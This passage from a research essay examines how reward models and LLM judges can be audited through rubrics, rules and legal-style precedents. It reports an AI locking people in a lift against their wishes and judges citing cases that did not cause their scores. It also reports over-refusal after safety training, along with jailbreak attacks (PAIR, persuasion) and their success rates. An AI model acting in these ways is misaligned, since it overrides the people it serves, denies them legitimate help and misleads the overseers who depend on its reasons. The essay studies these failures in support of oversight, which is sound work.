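This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two probabilities match. If the reward model gives 0.8, a judge that gives 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.19 and a judge that gives 0.2 adds 0.83.

The search uses reinforcement learning. A language model writes candidate rubrics, the judge applies each one to a set of pairs, and training reinforces the rubrics that bring the judge closer to the reward model. A summary of what worked then goes into the prompt for the next round.

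Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of ordinary users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. According to a rubric for the ordinary users' model, it scored concrete output highly "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. The model also seemed to favour answers that accepted the user's premise and sounded confident. The experts' model penalised invented details and long menus of options, and preferred refusals of under 60 words. On a separate task, the rubrics for a reward model that compared web pages gave more weight to content and layout than to working features, and in one example the model had preferred a page with broken buttons. An overseer could learn all this without a case base and act on it before training begins.

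The rubrics are still only approximate descriptions. For the ordinary users' reward model, they reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained directly on the users' own labels. A rubric that disagrees with the reward model on roughly a quarter of pairs can't reliably explain any particular score. Even where the two agree, the reward model may have reached its preference in another way. Sodhi and colleagues also say it is unclear whether deleting an unwanted criterion from a rubric and then training with the edited one would remove the unwanted behaviour.

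There was also a trade-off between accuracy and checkable arithmetic. Early rubrics for the experts' model relied on gates, and later ones on percentage weights like those in the table. The final rubrics, which were the most accurate, dropped most of the gates and weights and left the judge to combine the criteria, so an auditor can read the criteria but can't recompute the total.

ARGO is therefore better suited to auditing a reward model's general tendencies than to answering an objection to one score. It could also help build a case base, since the criteria it finds are candidates for the list of factors.

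### How far judges disagree about the same rule

A rule constrains scores only if judges read it the same way. He and colleagues gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift, told it to obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and described a city under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go down to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift to protect them from harm. It later applied the same law to let them out, because keeping them there might do more harm.

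To measure such disagreement, He and colleagues turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution into rules and asked five open-weight models whether the answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. That share exceeded 85% for two rules, one requiring an answer to recognise a right to equality and the other requiring it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

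Unanimity among five models is a demanding test. If each model independently departed from a shared reading 13% of the time, the five would fail to agree in half of the conversations. For them to disagree in 85% of conversations, each would have to depart from that reading about a third of the time. So the figure for the 20 rules is compatible with fairly good judges, but the two worst rules hardly constrain anything. A recipe, for example, gives a judge little basis for assessing "a desire solely for humanity's benefit."

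He and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to tell the judges how to interpret a rule, using 12 strategies adapted from legal practice, such as reading it narrowly or broadly. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, the judges were least consistent, or close to it, when they had no such instruction. The best strategy depended on the rule. Many strategies helped with a rule about making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit.

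The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. A language model proposed new wordings, and He and colleagues kept those that reduced disagreement, which they measured by entropy. With two possible verdicts, entropy is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. Average entropy for the five rules started between 0.27 and 0.41 and fell to between 0.02 and 0.10. This is a large improvement, but the judges were a single model given 12 prompts, each with a different interpretive strategy, so the experiment does not show that different models would agree on the new wordings.

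Rewriting a rule can also change what it requires. One rule originally required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the new version only forbids promoting or condoning them. A recipe arguably breaks the old rule but clearly satisfies the new one, so the judges unsurprisingly found the new one easier to apply. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected wordings saw no substantial shift in meaning. But the new rule allows an answer to discuss slavery without opposing it, which might have mattered to the people who wrote the old rule.

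### Detailed codes and illustrative cases in training

Precedents may work where rules are too vague or too rigid, and case law grounding did better with past decisions than with written guidelines. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made a related comparison in training. Its experiments changed the policy, the model that answers users, and did not include a reward model that scores answers by citing cases.

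The researchers started from deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written safety specifications before it answers. They used about 500 harmful requests to produce different sets of training examples. In one set, the reasoning followed a detailed safety code for the relevant type of harm. In another, it followed a few simple principles with illustrative cases. A third contained only refusals. They fine-tuned two eight-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Deepthought-8B, on each set.

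The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark that succeeded. In the PAIR attack, another language model keeps rewording the request until it works. The PAP attack uses persuasion, in this case misrepresenting who is asking or why.

| Model and attack | Before training | Refusals only | Detailed code | Simple principles and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, no attack | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
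| LLaMA, PAIR | 44.4 | 37.1 | 38.0 | 30.5 |
| LLaMA, PAP | 19.4 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 12.2 |
| Deepthought, no attack | 6.2 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Deepthought, PAIR | 84.0 | 51.4 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| Deepthought, PAP | 48.7 | 6.1 | 39.7 | 31.1 |

Training with cases was safer than training with the detailed code in every row, by 1.3 to 8.7 percentage points. Training on refusals alone was safer still in five of the six rows, but it made the models refuse many harmless requests. Jin and colleagues measured this over-refusal with XSTest, a set of safe requests that can sound dangerous, such as how to "eliminate jobs" at a company. After training with cases, LLaMA accepted 85.2% of these requests, down from 88.0%, and Deepthought accepted 86.6%, down from 88.8%. Training with the detailed code lowered acceptance more.

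The experiment does not establish that cases teach better than rules, because the models that learned from cases also had a much shorter code. No group was trained on the simple principles alone, so the benefit could have come from the cases or from dropping a long, distracting list of rules. Jin and colleagues suggest that detailed codes drew the models' attention to the listed hazards and away from others.

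Putting the material only in a prompt gave mixed results. The PAIR jailbreak attack succeeded against the untrained LLaMA in 44.4% of attempts without a prompt, 78.3% with the detailed code and 72.2% with the cases. Both prompts helped Deepthought, and the cases helped more than the code.

Jin and colleagues then developed CADA, which adds reinforcement learning. CADA lowered PAIR's success rate to 20.4% against LLaMA and 76.2% against Deepthought, and raised acceptance of the safe requests to 89.1% and 91.2%. They did not train a comparison model on the detailed code in the same way, so these gains are not evidence that cases work better than codes. The reward was one point for refusing a harmful request with any reasoning, zero for refusing without reasoning, and minus one for complying. It did not depend on whether the reasoning used the cases correctly, so CADA does not test whether cases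 can justify a score.

### Rules that get their content from cases

The better-performing models in Jin and colleagues' comparison learned from both principles and cases, and legal systems usually combine them too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, French law on civil wrongs rests on five fairly short articles of the civil code. A judgment must cite at least one of these articles and does not mention earlier cases, but lawyers regularly cite a vast body of decisions to show the court what the articles mean. Caputo favours a similar combination for AI, in which cases give general rules their content.

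Suppose the rule about legal answers is in force, and a user asks about the deposit on "my flat in Leeds". The rule leaves open whether naming a city counts as naming a country. A reviewer decides that it does, and the reward model cites both the rule and that decision in later scores. Another user mentions only that they paid in pounds, and neither the rule nor the earlier case settles whether that is enough. People can now challenge the standard by arguing about the rule, or the reward model's application of it by arguing about the cases.

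People who accept this combination could still disagree with supporters of binding cases about how to handle mistakes. Suppose a reviewer wrongly decides that paying in pounds is enough to identify the country, although Egypt and Lebanon also use pounds. If cases only illustrate the rule, the next judge can return to its text and ignore the mistake. If cases are binding, the reward model must follow the mistaken decision until the developer or a public court, whichever has the authority, overrules it.

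Lamond argues in an encyclopedia entry that fairness does not require a court to repeat a mistake, because one person's undeserved luck does not entitle anyone else to the same. Predictability is a better reason to follow mistaken decisions, and it matters most when many people with different values make the decisions. A reward model's reviewers also differ in their values, and developers often replace their judge models. This is a reason to make past decisions somewhat binding, but a weaker one when a decision is clearly bad and someone can correct it quickly.

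The two sides would also disagree about what happens when the rule changes. If a public vote replaces the rule about legal answers, those who put rules first would say the decisions interpreting it lapse too. Supporters of binding cases would want someone to review each decision, because the reasons for some of them might still apply. In the meantime, a reward model would need instructions on which old cases it could still cite.

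Some of this depends on how much precedents narrow the range of readings. He et al. list precedent among the law's remedies for ambiguity, but they tested only interpretive instructions and new wordings. Their experiment would be easy to extend by giving the same five judges a few decided cases under each rule. If the judges then agreed more often on new conversations, and agreed with the people who had decided the cases, that would be a good reason to attach precedents to a constitution.

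## Do the cited cases determine the score?

Rules and cases make a score accountable only if the score depends on them, which a sceptic can doubt. Suppose a reward model rejects the deposit answer because training biased it against short answers. It then searches the case base for rejected answers that have something in common with this one, finds Nos. 212 and 340, and looks for a difference that lets it set No. 87 aside. The resulting record is true but doesn't explain the score. A large case base nearly always contains something to cite, and language models are good at finding it. The judge models that were swayed by false dates but never mentioned them show that this worry is realistic.

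The real cause of a score matters because the language model is trained on the score, not the record. If short answers score badly, it will learn to write long ones, even if every record gives the missing country as the reason.

Research on human judges gives the sceptic some support. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. Yet in their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and did not mention the defendant's characteristics. In *Judges in the Lab*, an experiment with 299 judges from seven countries, the effect of precedent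 was also barely detectable.

A judge may be right to disregard a weak precedent, though, and the defendant's influence may not be typical. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) had 61 federal judges decide a car accident case. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did.

When precedent forces a verdict, an auditor can check it against the case base, so its cause matters less. In open cases, where precedent doesn't settle the verdict, the auditor needs the citations to show which standard the reward model is applying, and the citations can show this only if the cited cases affected the verdict. Whether the cases could have affected it depends on whether the reward model computes its verdict from them, writes it after reading them, or reaches it first and attaches them afterwards.

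### Computing the verdict from the cases

In a nearest-neighbour vote, the cited cases determine the verdict arithmetically. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) gives this as one reason for the method's popularity, since the neighbours show which stored examples a prediction depends on. But the choice of neighbours depends on a measure of distance, which somebody has to choose or a model has to learn. Chen and Shah point out that random forests and gradient boosting, two common methods that do not look like votes over past cases, are weighted nearest-neighbour methods with a learned distance. A reward model's bias against short answers could therefore persist in a distance measure that places short answers close to rejected ones, and recounting the votes would not reveal it.

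A binding rule also computes its verdicts from the cases, but only for outputs that precedent settles, whereas AA-CBR, a method that combines case-based reasoning with a formal theory of argument, gives a verdict on every output. It starts from a default outcome and treats each past case as a possible argument against that outcome or against another case. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2021) gives a simple example from criminal law. The default is "not guilty", and the only past case is a homicide for which the court found the defendant guilty. A new defendant killed someone in self-defence. No past case involves self-defence, so AA-CBR returns "guilty". Once a court acquits such a defendant, the acquittal defeats the earlier case whenever a new case involves both homicide and self-defence.

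The program works as follows:

1. A past case attacks another with the opposite outcome if it has all the other's features, unless a third case with the attacker's outcome lies between them.
2. The new case attacks every past case that has a feature it lacks, which removes that case as irrelevant.
3. The program accepts whatever nothing attacks, rejects whatever an accepted case attacks, and then accepts anything whose attackers it has all rejected. It repeats this until nothing changes.
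4. If it has accepted the default, the default outcome is the verdict. Otherwise the verdict is the opposite.

Suppose the default verdict for the deposit answer is "acceptable". In Nos. 212 and 340, the law differs between countries and the answer states one rule as certain. No. 87 has both of these features, and its user also named the country. No. 87 attacks the other two, but it is removed because the user in the new case did not name the country. Nos. 212 and 340 then defeat the default, and the verdict is "not acceptable". If the user had named the country, No. 87 would have stayed in and defeated the other two, and the default would have stood. The reason for setting No. 87 aside is a step in this calculation, so it cannot have been added after the verdict was reached.

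AA-CBR's completeness has a drawback. The reason model would have left the self-defence case open, because self-defence was a new factor in the defendant's favour. AA-CBR does not represent which side a feature favours, so it applies the old verdict until somebody decides otherwise.

Contradictory records cause a further problem. If the case base contains two homicides with identical features, one conviction and one acquittal, the two cases attack each other and the program can accept neither. It cannot accept the default either, so the verdict is "guilty" even though no accepted case supports it. Paulino-Passos and Toni observe that "the incoherence itself" then decides the outcome. Preference labels often disagree, so this would happen regularly in a reward model.

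Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, tested ways of handling contradictory cases on records of whether 6,172 American defendants reoffended. Averaged over a range of settings, AA-CBR was 49.1% accurate when they left contradictions in place and 64.1% when they kept only the majority outcome for each set of features. With tuned settings it reached about 66%, compared with 67% to 68% for a decision tree. On simulated claims for a welfare benefit, both methods exceeded 99%. Computing the verdict from cases was therefore almost as accurate as using a decision tree on these two datasets, but both were tables of facts such as age and number of previous offences, so nobody had to extract the features from free text.

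The sceptic's objection still applies to that extraction. A model that already leans towards rejection can influence the calculation through how it describes the case, for example by deciding whether the user named a country. A developer could reduce the risk by having the coder list the features before the program retrieves any precedents. The coder could still describe the output unfairly, but could not tailor the description to the available cases.

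### Attaching cases to a finished verdict

Some systems openly find cases to support a verdict that another model has already reached. In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma use precedents this way to explain the output of a classifier that assigns each case to one of two outcomes. Their method requires the classifier's training cases and knowledge of which outcome each feature favors, but not access to the classifier's internal workings.

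Suppose a classifier awards *Bribed*, the undecided trade secret case from the discussion of CATO, to the plaintiff. The program takes that outcome as given and cites *Deceived*, a past win for the plaintiff. An imaginary opponent raises the differences between the two cases, and the program responds as CATO would, by replacing deception with bribery and availability elsewhere with reverse engineering. These substitutions give *Deceived* exactly the factors of *Bribed*, and a past win with those factors would force a win for the plaintiff in *Bribed*. Precedent therefore supports the classifier's verdict if the reader accepts both substitutions.

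This gives a reader something definite to dispute. But Prakken and Ratsma prove that the program can defend the classifier's verdict whenever at least one past case with that outcome shares a supporting factor with the new one and every distinction has a permitted reply. The permitted replies include simply declaring that a difference does not matter. The program can defend a verdict even when precedent forces the opposite outcome, although Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that such a justification is weak, and it reveals that the verdict would make the case base inconsistent. Their theorem effectively proves the sceptic's claim for this design, since the program can defend almost any verdict.

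It also follows that the explanation cannot show what caused the verdict. Imagine two classifiers, one that reacts to bribery and another that reacts to the length of the case file. If both award *Bribed* to the plaintiff, the method produces the same explanation for both. Deleting *Deceived* afterwards would change the citation but could not change the verdict. (*Deceived* may have influenced the classifier in training, but the method does not measure that.)

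Prakken and Ratsma are clear about this limit, and present the method as a way to understand and criticise an output. A developer could use it to find scores that contradict precedent or depend on an implausible substitution. Prakken and Ratsma leave open how well the method suits non-linear models, in which the effect of one feature depends on others, and reward models built from language models are of this kind.

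### Reading the cases before deciding

Past cases can influence a language model's verdict if it reads them first, but not necessarily in the way its explanation describes. Yao and colleagues, whose example of a refund request for a computer game appeared earlier, separated the influence of a past case's recorded outcome from that of its facts.

One person paraphrased nine public policies, including rules on refunds, warranties and tax penalties, and wrote 310 requests. Yao and colleagues kept the 65 on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave mixed verdicts over four tries. The same person then wrote six near-copies of each, changing one to five details. Under the policy, three deserved approval and three deserved denial. DeepSeek decided each request again with one of these sets of three shown as past cases. Their outcomes were all marked "approve", all marked "deny", or left out. The table shows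 how often DeepSeek approved the request, compared with 55.1% when it saw no past cases.

| Outcomes shown | Beside approvable cases | Beside deniable cases |
|---|---|---|
| All "approve" | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| All "deny" | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the cited cases' recorded outcomes from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 41.7 percentage points on average (95% interval 31.3 to 52.0). The effect was 32.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna on the same requests. On a second set of 34 requests under fictional policies, it was 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

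The recorded outcomes affected even requests on which a model's verdict was consistent without them. When Luna saw no past cases, it gave the same verdict in all six tries on 45 of the 65 requests, and the recorded outcomes still moved its approval rate on those 45 by 27.2 points. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect on the fictional policies from 55.1 to 37.5 points, but it also made DeepSeek deny more requests overall, which may explain part of the reduction.

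In another run, the effect of the recorded outcomes depended heavily on how closely the past cases resembled the request. The outcomes moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 42.7 points when the cases were near-copies of the request, but by only 9.0 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The interval for the smaller effect starts at zero. Most precedents in a reward model's case base would probably not be near-copies of a new output, so their outcomes might have little influence even when the model cites them.

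The facts of the past cases shifted decisions in the opposite direction. With no outcomes shown, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26.2 percentage points lower beside approvable cases than beside deniable ones (interval 12.8 to 40.0). For Luna, the gap was 21.0 points. The effect did not depend much on how closely the cases resembled the request, since the gap was still 22.3 points when the cases came from a different request.

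DeepSeek approved 55.1% of new requests when it was shown no past cases, but 44.1% when it was shown three approvable requests that the record correctly marked as approved. If it then cited those cases to justify an approval, it would be citing cases that, on average, had made approval less likely.

#### Whether DeepSeek was distinguishing

The facts might affect the score through something like what lawyers call distinguishing, which means not following a past case because its facts differ in a way that matters. In the computer game example, the policy guarantees a refund only for games played for under two hours. The near-copies that could be approved had at most 1.5 hours of play and the new request had three, so a court could distinguish them for that reason.

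The results with recorded outcomes fit this reading fairly well. Approval was highest when weaker requests had succeeded and lowest when stronger ones had failed, which are the two situations where a fortiori reasoning gives a clear answer. In the other two situations, the new request differs from the precedents in ways that would justify a different result.

But the facts had about as large an effect when DeepSeek saw no outcomes, and so had no decisions to distinguish. Distinguishing a favourable precedent also removes a reason for approval without adding a reason for denial, so a court that set aside all three cases would decide as if it had found none. DeepSeek's approval rate, however, was 22.3 points lower with unmarked approvable cases than after a search that returned no cases.

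A lower approval rate could still be correct if the approvable cases drew attention to something that the policy requires and the new request lacks. The drop should then be concentrated among requests that deserve denial. Three people judged 40 of the requests from the written policies alone and reached a verdict on 39. Compared with deniable cases, approvable cases lowered approval by 24.6 points on requests the people would approve and by 23.3 points on requests they would deny. The interval for the difference between these two drops runs from −25 to +24 points, so the comparison could have missed a sizeable gap, but there is no sign that DeepSeek checked whether the missing feature mattered.

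Yao and colleagues suggest two explanations. DeepSeek may infer from the approvable cases what the new request lacks, whether or not the policy requires it, or the request may simply look worse beside stronger ones. Telling these apart would require cases that are approvable for reasons unrelated to anything the new request lacks, and only four of the 65 requests had such cases. On either explanation, DeepSeek compares the cases without checking whether the difference is relevant under the rules, the step that makes distinguishing legitimate.

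#### Rechecking the stored outcomes

Because recorded outcomes are so influential, errors in them spread to new decisions. Yao and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts, then showing DeepSeek the new verdict instead of the stored one. When a quarter of the stored outcomes were reversed at random, errors in the outcomes shown moved DeepSeek's decisions by 15.7 points. They aimed to cut this effect by at least 70%. Four versions of the check cut it by an estimated 31% to 50%, but none of these reductions was clearly different from zero.

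The planned measure also counted the checking model's own errors. A later analysis measured only how far decisions moved in the direction of the reversed outcomes. Unchecked records moved them by 18.3 points, and checked records by between −2.0 and 5.9. When the reversed outcomes belonged to the cases most likely to be retrieved, unchecked records moved decisions by 40.2 points and checked records by between 4.9 and 9.8. The check therefore seems to remove most of the harm from bad records but add some errors.

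Replacing the stored outcome would defeat the purpose of citing precedents, because the citation would no longer show what a person had decided. It would make more sense to keep the stored outcome and send any disagreement to a reviewer.

### Influence from earlier scores

Verdicts that no record would cite can also affect a judge model's scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which was actually a random number below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in that condition. The average fell by 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and by 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and their pass rates fell by 22 and 14 percentage points. The added text contained more than the earlier score, so that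 score may not account for the whole drop.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 222 messages that an older system had misclassified. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the errors when it could not see the old label and 11.3% when it could. Warning the model to ignore earlier labels or scores worked on a related set of messages but not on the one scoring task where they tried it, and step-by-step reasoning increased the effect of the earlier score on that task. Hiding the earlier score is safer than relying on a warning or step-by-step reasoning.

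Verdicts on other items also influence a model's judgment. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models judge computer code, online comments and meals after a conversation in which 90% of the earlier answers were "yes" or 90% were "no". The earlier answers shifted the next one in their direction by about five percentage points on average, and the effect was roughly twice as large on items about which a model was uncertain. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the reverse pattern, accepting 73.0% of research proposals that immediately followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

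The experiment by Yao and colleagues helps explain these opposite results, because the outcomes of past cases pulled scores toward them while the facts pushed scores away. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested the same two influences separately, in prompts that contained 25 items at once. Replacing the verdicts that the model had already written changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the texts of the other items changed 9% to 26%. Reassigning items to new random batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions about harmful comments and students' answers, compared with 4% to 8% for trivial changes such as rewording the instruction. Accuracy barely changed, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

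A citation can mislead by omission. If a reward model scores 25 outputs in one prompt, the other 24 may affect each score without appearing in any record. A developer who wants citations to account for the score should give each output its own prompt and include only the cases that the record will list.

### Testing whether a citation is faithful

An auditor can test whether a cited case influenced the score in the way recorded by changing something about the case and observing the score. Because a judge model's verdicts vary even when the prompt stays the same, the change has to have a larger effect than rerunning the same prompt. In the experiment on rechecking, for example, DeepSeek's decision differed 14.7% of the time when Yao and colleagues reran the same prompt.

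The most obvious test is to remove the cited cases. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, use a test of this kind on fragments of text that supposedly explain a classifier's prediction. In terms of precedents, let p(v | A) be the probability of verdict v when the model sees all the retrieved cases, and let C be the cases it cites. Two quantities are then

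removal effect = max(0, p(v | A) − p(v | A without C))

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(v | A) − p(v | C alone))

A large removal effect means that the verdict depended on the cited cases, and a sufficiency near 1 means that those cases were enough to produce it. Suppose the probability of rejecting the deposit answer is 0.90 with all three cases, 0.88 without No. 212, 0.89 without No. 340 and 0.50 without either. Removing one of these two cases lowers the probability by at most 0.02, because the other still supports the rejection, but removing both lowers it by 0.40. An auditor who removed only single cases would see little effect from either, so groups of similar cases have to be removed as well.

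Removing a cited case shows that the case affected the score, but not which part of it did. Reversing only the recorded outcome tests the effect of that part. If the score stays the same when "not acceptable" is changed to "acceptable" in both cited cases, the model was not following those decisions. If the score changes, the model may have applied the precedents properly, or it may only have copied the outcomes of whatever cases it was given.

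Swapping in an irrelevant case with the same outcome helps separate those possibilities. If the score moves just as much, the shared features in the record did not affect it. The DA-RAC experiments used random precedents for this purpose, and Yao and colleagues used borrowed cases. The latter experiment showed that DeepSeek's response to recorded outcomes depended heavily on resemblance, while its response to facts did not. However, the test's reliability depends on the choice of irrelevant case. The borrowed cases came under the same policy and often depended on the same rules, so they were not wholly irrelevant.

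None of these changes tests the stated reason directly, but an auditor could do so by editing the feature the record relies on. If the auditor deletes the country from No. 87 without changing anything else that could matter, such as the question's length or fluency, the record's reason for setting that case aside no longer applies, and the probability of rejection should fall. If it doesn't, the distinction probably didn't affect the score. A citation can pass all of these tests and still report a bad reason. Namazov and colleagues found that the fragments behind a classifier's predictions about human rights judgments differed substantially from the reasons legal experts gave, even though the fragments scored well on removal and sufficiency.

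Changing the prompt cannot show how a case affected the reward model during training. If No. 212 was also one of the model's training labels, its influence on the parameters remains after an auditor deletes it from the prompt. The direct test is to train a second reward model without that label and compare the two scores. This takes a lot of compute, and removing one label among many thousands will rarely make a visible difference, especially if similar ones remain. Methods that need less compute estimate a label's influence from the adjustments it causes in training, but the estimates can be rough for large models. Even an accurate estimate would show only whether the label raised or lowered the score, not why. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping the case base out of the training data. The cited cases could then affect a score only through the prompt, where an auditor can change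 them.

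## Can language models identify factors and draw distinctions?

Deleting the country from No. 87 would test the reason for setting that case aside, but only someone who already knew the country mattered would think to delete it. Binding precedent, unlike guidance by similar cases, requires a list of such factors for every case. People can't list the factors by hand for every output in a training run, so the choice between the two approaches depends partly on how well language models can find them.

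Small coding errors can reverse a binding verdict. In the earlier worked example, if the coder misses the false fact in response B, the reason model forces acceptance. If the coder imagines a false fact in response A, the precedent that should have bound the verdict on A no longer does. Even a coder who gets each factor right 98% of the time, with independent errors, will get a list of ten right only 82% of the time, and two lists right 67%. Many of these errors won't affect the verdict, but an auditor can't tell which ones do without recoding the cases.

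### Finding factors in text

*Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation* (Ashley, 2026) reports that, with suitable prompts, language models can identify factors and their magnitudes. Users of HYPO, which Ashley designed, had to enter these themselves, and Ashley now calls hand-built models of legal argument "passé".

It is less clear how consistently models do this. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) used ten factors for credit card applications, such as a low debt-to-income ratio or a history of late payments. A language model wrote a short description of an applicant for each combination of factors. The researchers kept a description only if a model could recover exactly the right factors from it. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite later extracted factors from these descriptions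 with the same prompt, they were right only about 80% of the time. Both models are old, and current ones may be more consistent. A developer can check a model's consistency by having it list the factors in the same outputs twice and comparing the lists.

The experiment's main purpose was to avoid coding past cases. Past cases stay as ordinary text, and only the new case gets a list of factors. For each past case, a language model judges whether the list covers that case's whole situation. If it does, the model identifies which of the listed factors the case has, and AA-CBR calculates the verdict as before. If it doesn't, the past case is left out, as No. 87 was in the deposit example.

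The models too often judged past cases to be covered. A new case with six of the ten factors covers only 2⁶⁻¹⁰, or about 6%, of the possible past cases, so the models had many chances to wrongly keep a case that wasn't covered. With six factors, the new method using GPT-4o reached the correct AA-CBR verdict 24% or 46% of the time, depending on the default outcome. GPT-4o scored between 54% and 64% when it read all the cases in one prompt. With all ten factors, the new method scored 98% and 96%, while the single prompts scored between 18% and 80%.

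Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that formal reasoning becomes more valuable as the number of factors grows. But a new case with all ten factors includes the factors of every possible past case, so a model that always answers "yes" is always correct. AI outputs will usually have only a few of the factors on a long list, so the poor result with six factors is more relevant to reward models.

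### Reading factors from activations

A coder might also detect a factor but leave it out of the record. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* tests whether CATO's 26 factors can be detected in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The researchers ran three small open models on 6,992 short invented passages that each expressed a factor and 901 that expressed none. They used about half of the passages to train a probe for each factor. A probe is a simple classifier that calculates a weighted sum of the activations.

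The researchers measured each probe by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random passage with the factor scores higher than a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For every factor, the best probe scored at least 0.998 on the remaining passages in all three models. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the activations as a large set of features, few of them active at once. A single well-chosen feature reached an AUC between 0.86 and 1.00, depending on the factor.

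An auditor could use such a probe to check a written claim. Suppose that, according to a record, the user named no country, but a probe trained to detect named countries gives a high score while the reward model processes the question. Either the record or the probe is wrong, and a person should check which. The probe would be most useful for finding factors the record omits, because the auditor then has no written claim to check.

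But a classifier that used only words and pairs of words also achieved a near-perfect AUC, so the probes may have detected little more than vocabulary. This is more likely because the same process generated the training and test passages. In the smallest model, one feature was the best single indicator both that competitors could reverse-engineer a product and that the defendant had done so. An auditor who saw a high value for that feature couldn't tell which of the two the model had detected.

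Information can also be present in the activations without affecting the verdict, and the experiment did not test whether it had an effect. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) similarly warns that citations are not sufficient evidence of faithful reasoning. A probe can therefore supplement the tests of faithful citation but can't replace them. It also needs labelled examples of a factor that somebody has already defined, so it can't reveal that the list of factors is incomplete.

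### Comparing cases once the factors are known

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* separates comparing cases from reading them. Its researchers gave models pairs of invented trade secret cases as lists of factors, four per case, and set three tasks:

1. **Find the distinctions.** These are factors that helped the winner of the precedent and are missing from the new case, and factors in the new case that help the other side and were missing from the precedent.
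2. **Assess one distinction.** The model decides whether a lawyer could emphasise it and whether a lawyer could downplay it, using CATO's hierarchy.
3. **Find every significant distinction.** A distinction is significant if a lawyer can emphasise it and can't downplay it.

The second task has exact rules. As in CATO, one side can downplay a missing factor if another factor in the new case supports the same legal concern, and the other side can emphasise it if none does. A weak link in the hierarchy doesn't count if an opposing factor has a strong link to the same concern. A factor may bear on several concerns, so one side can sometimes downplay a missing factor while the other emphasises it.

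The researchers tested five reasoning models from 2025 on 253 pairs per task. All five completed the first task perfectly. On the second, their accuracy ranged from 64.82% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92.09% for GPT-5. On the third, it ranged from 11.46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 33.99% for a version of Qwen3.

On the third task, one wrong or missing distinction made the whole answer wrong, but accumulated small errors don't explain GPT-5's result. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions. If GPT-5 had judged each one independently with 92% accuracy, it would have got all eight right about half the time, but it scored below 34%. The models evidently had trouble keeping track of the whole comparison. In one example, gpt-oss-120b considered it significant that the two companies' products were identical in the new case but not in the precedent. It overlooked that the defendant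 in the precedent had used invasive techniques, which supported the same legal issue.

Current models may do better than these scores. Reasoning at length made a large difference on the third task, where a version of Qwen3 without extended reasoning scored 0%, and models have become much better at such reasoning since 2025. GPT-5 used 45% more reasoning tokens on its wrong answers to the second task than on its right ones, probably because harder questions take longer and models get them wrong more often. If so, unusually long reasoning could help a developer choose which comparisons to send to a person.

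This weakness matters less for binding precedent than for a judge model that reads similar cases and works out for itself which differences count. Under the result model, a precedent forces its outcome exactly when there are no distinctions to find in the first task. Every language model could do that task, and a short program could too. The other two tasks also follow fixed rules, and the researchers used a program to compute the right answers. A developer could therefore ask a language model only for the factors and leave the comparison to a program.

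Models also make errors when they write up the comparison. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, asked eight models to write three-move arguments like HYPO's, again from lists of factors. When the precedents were suitable, the models invented fewer than one factor for every ten in the cases, but they often left out relevant ones. In another test, the cases had no factors in common and the models had instructions to stop, but most produced an argument anyway. A reward model that did this would present an open case as one that precedent supports. A program can prevent this by checking for shared factors first, and can catch invented factors by comparing the finished text with the lists.

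### Precedents that no longer count

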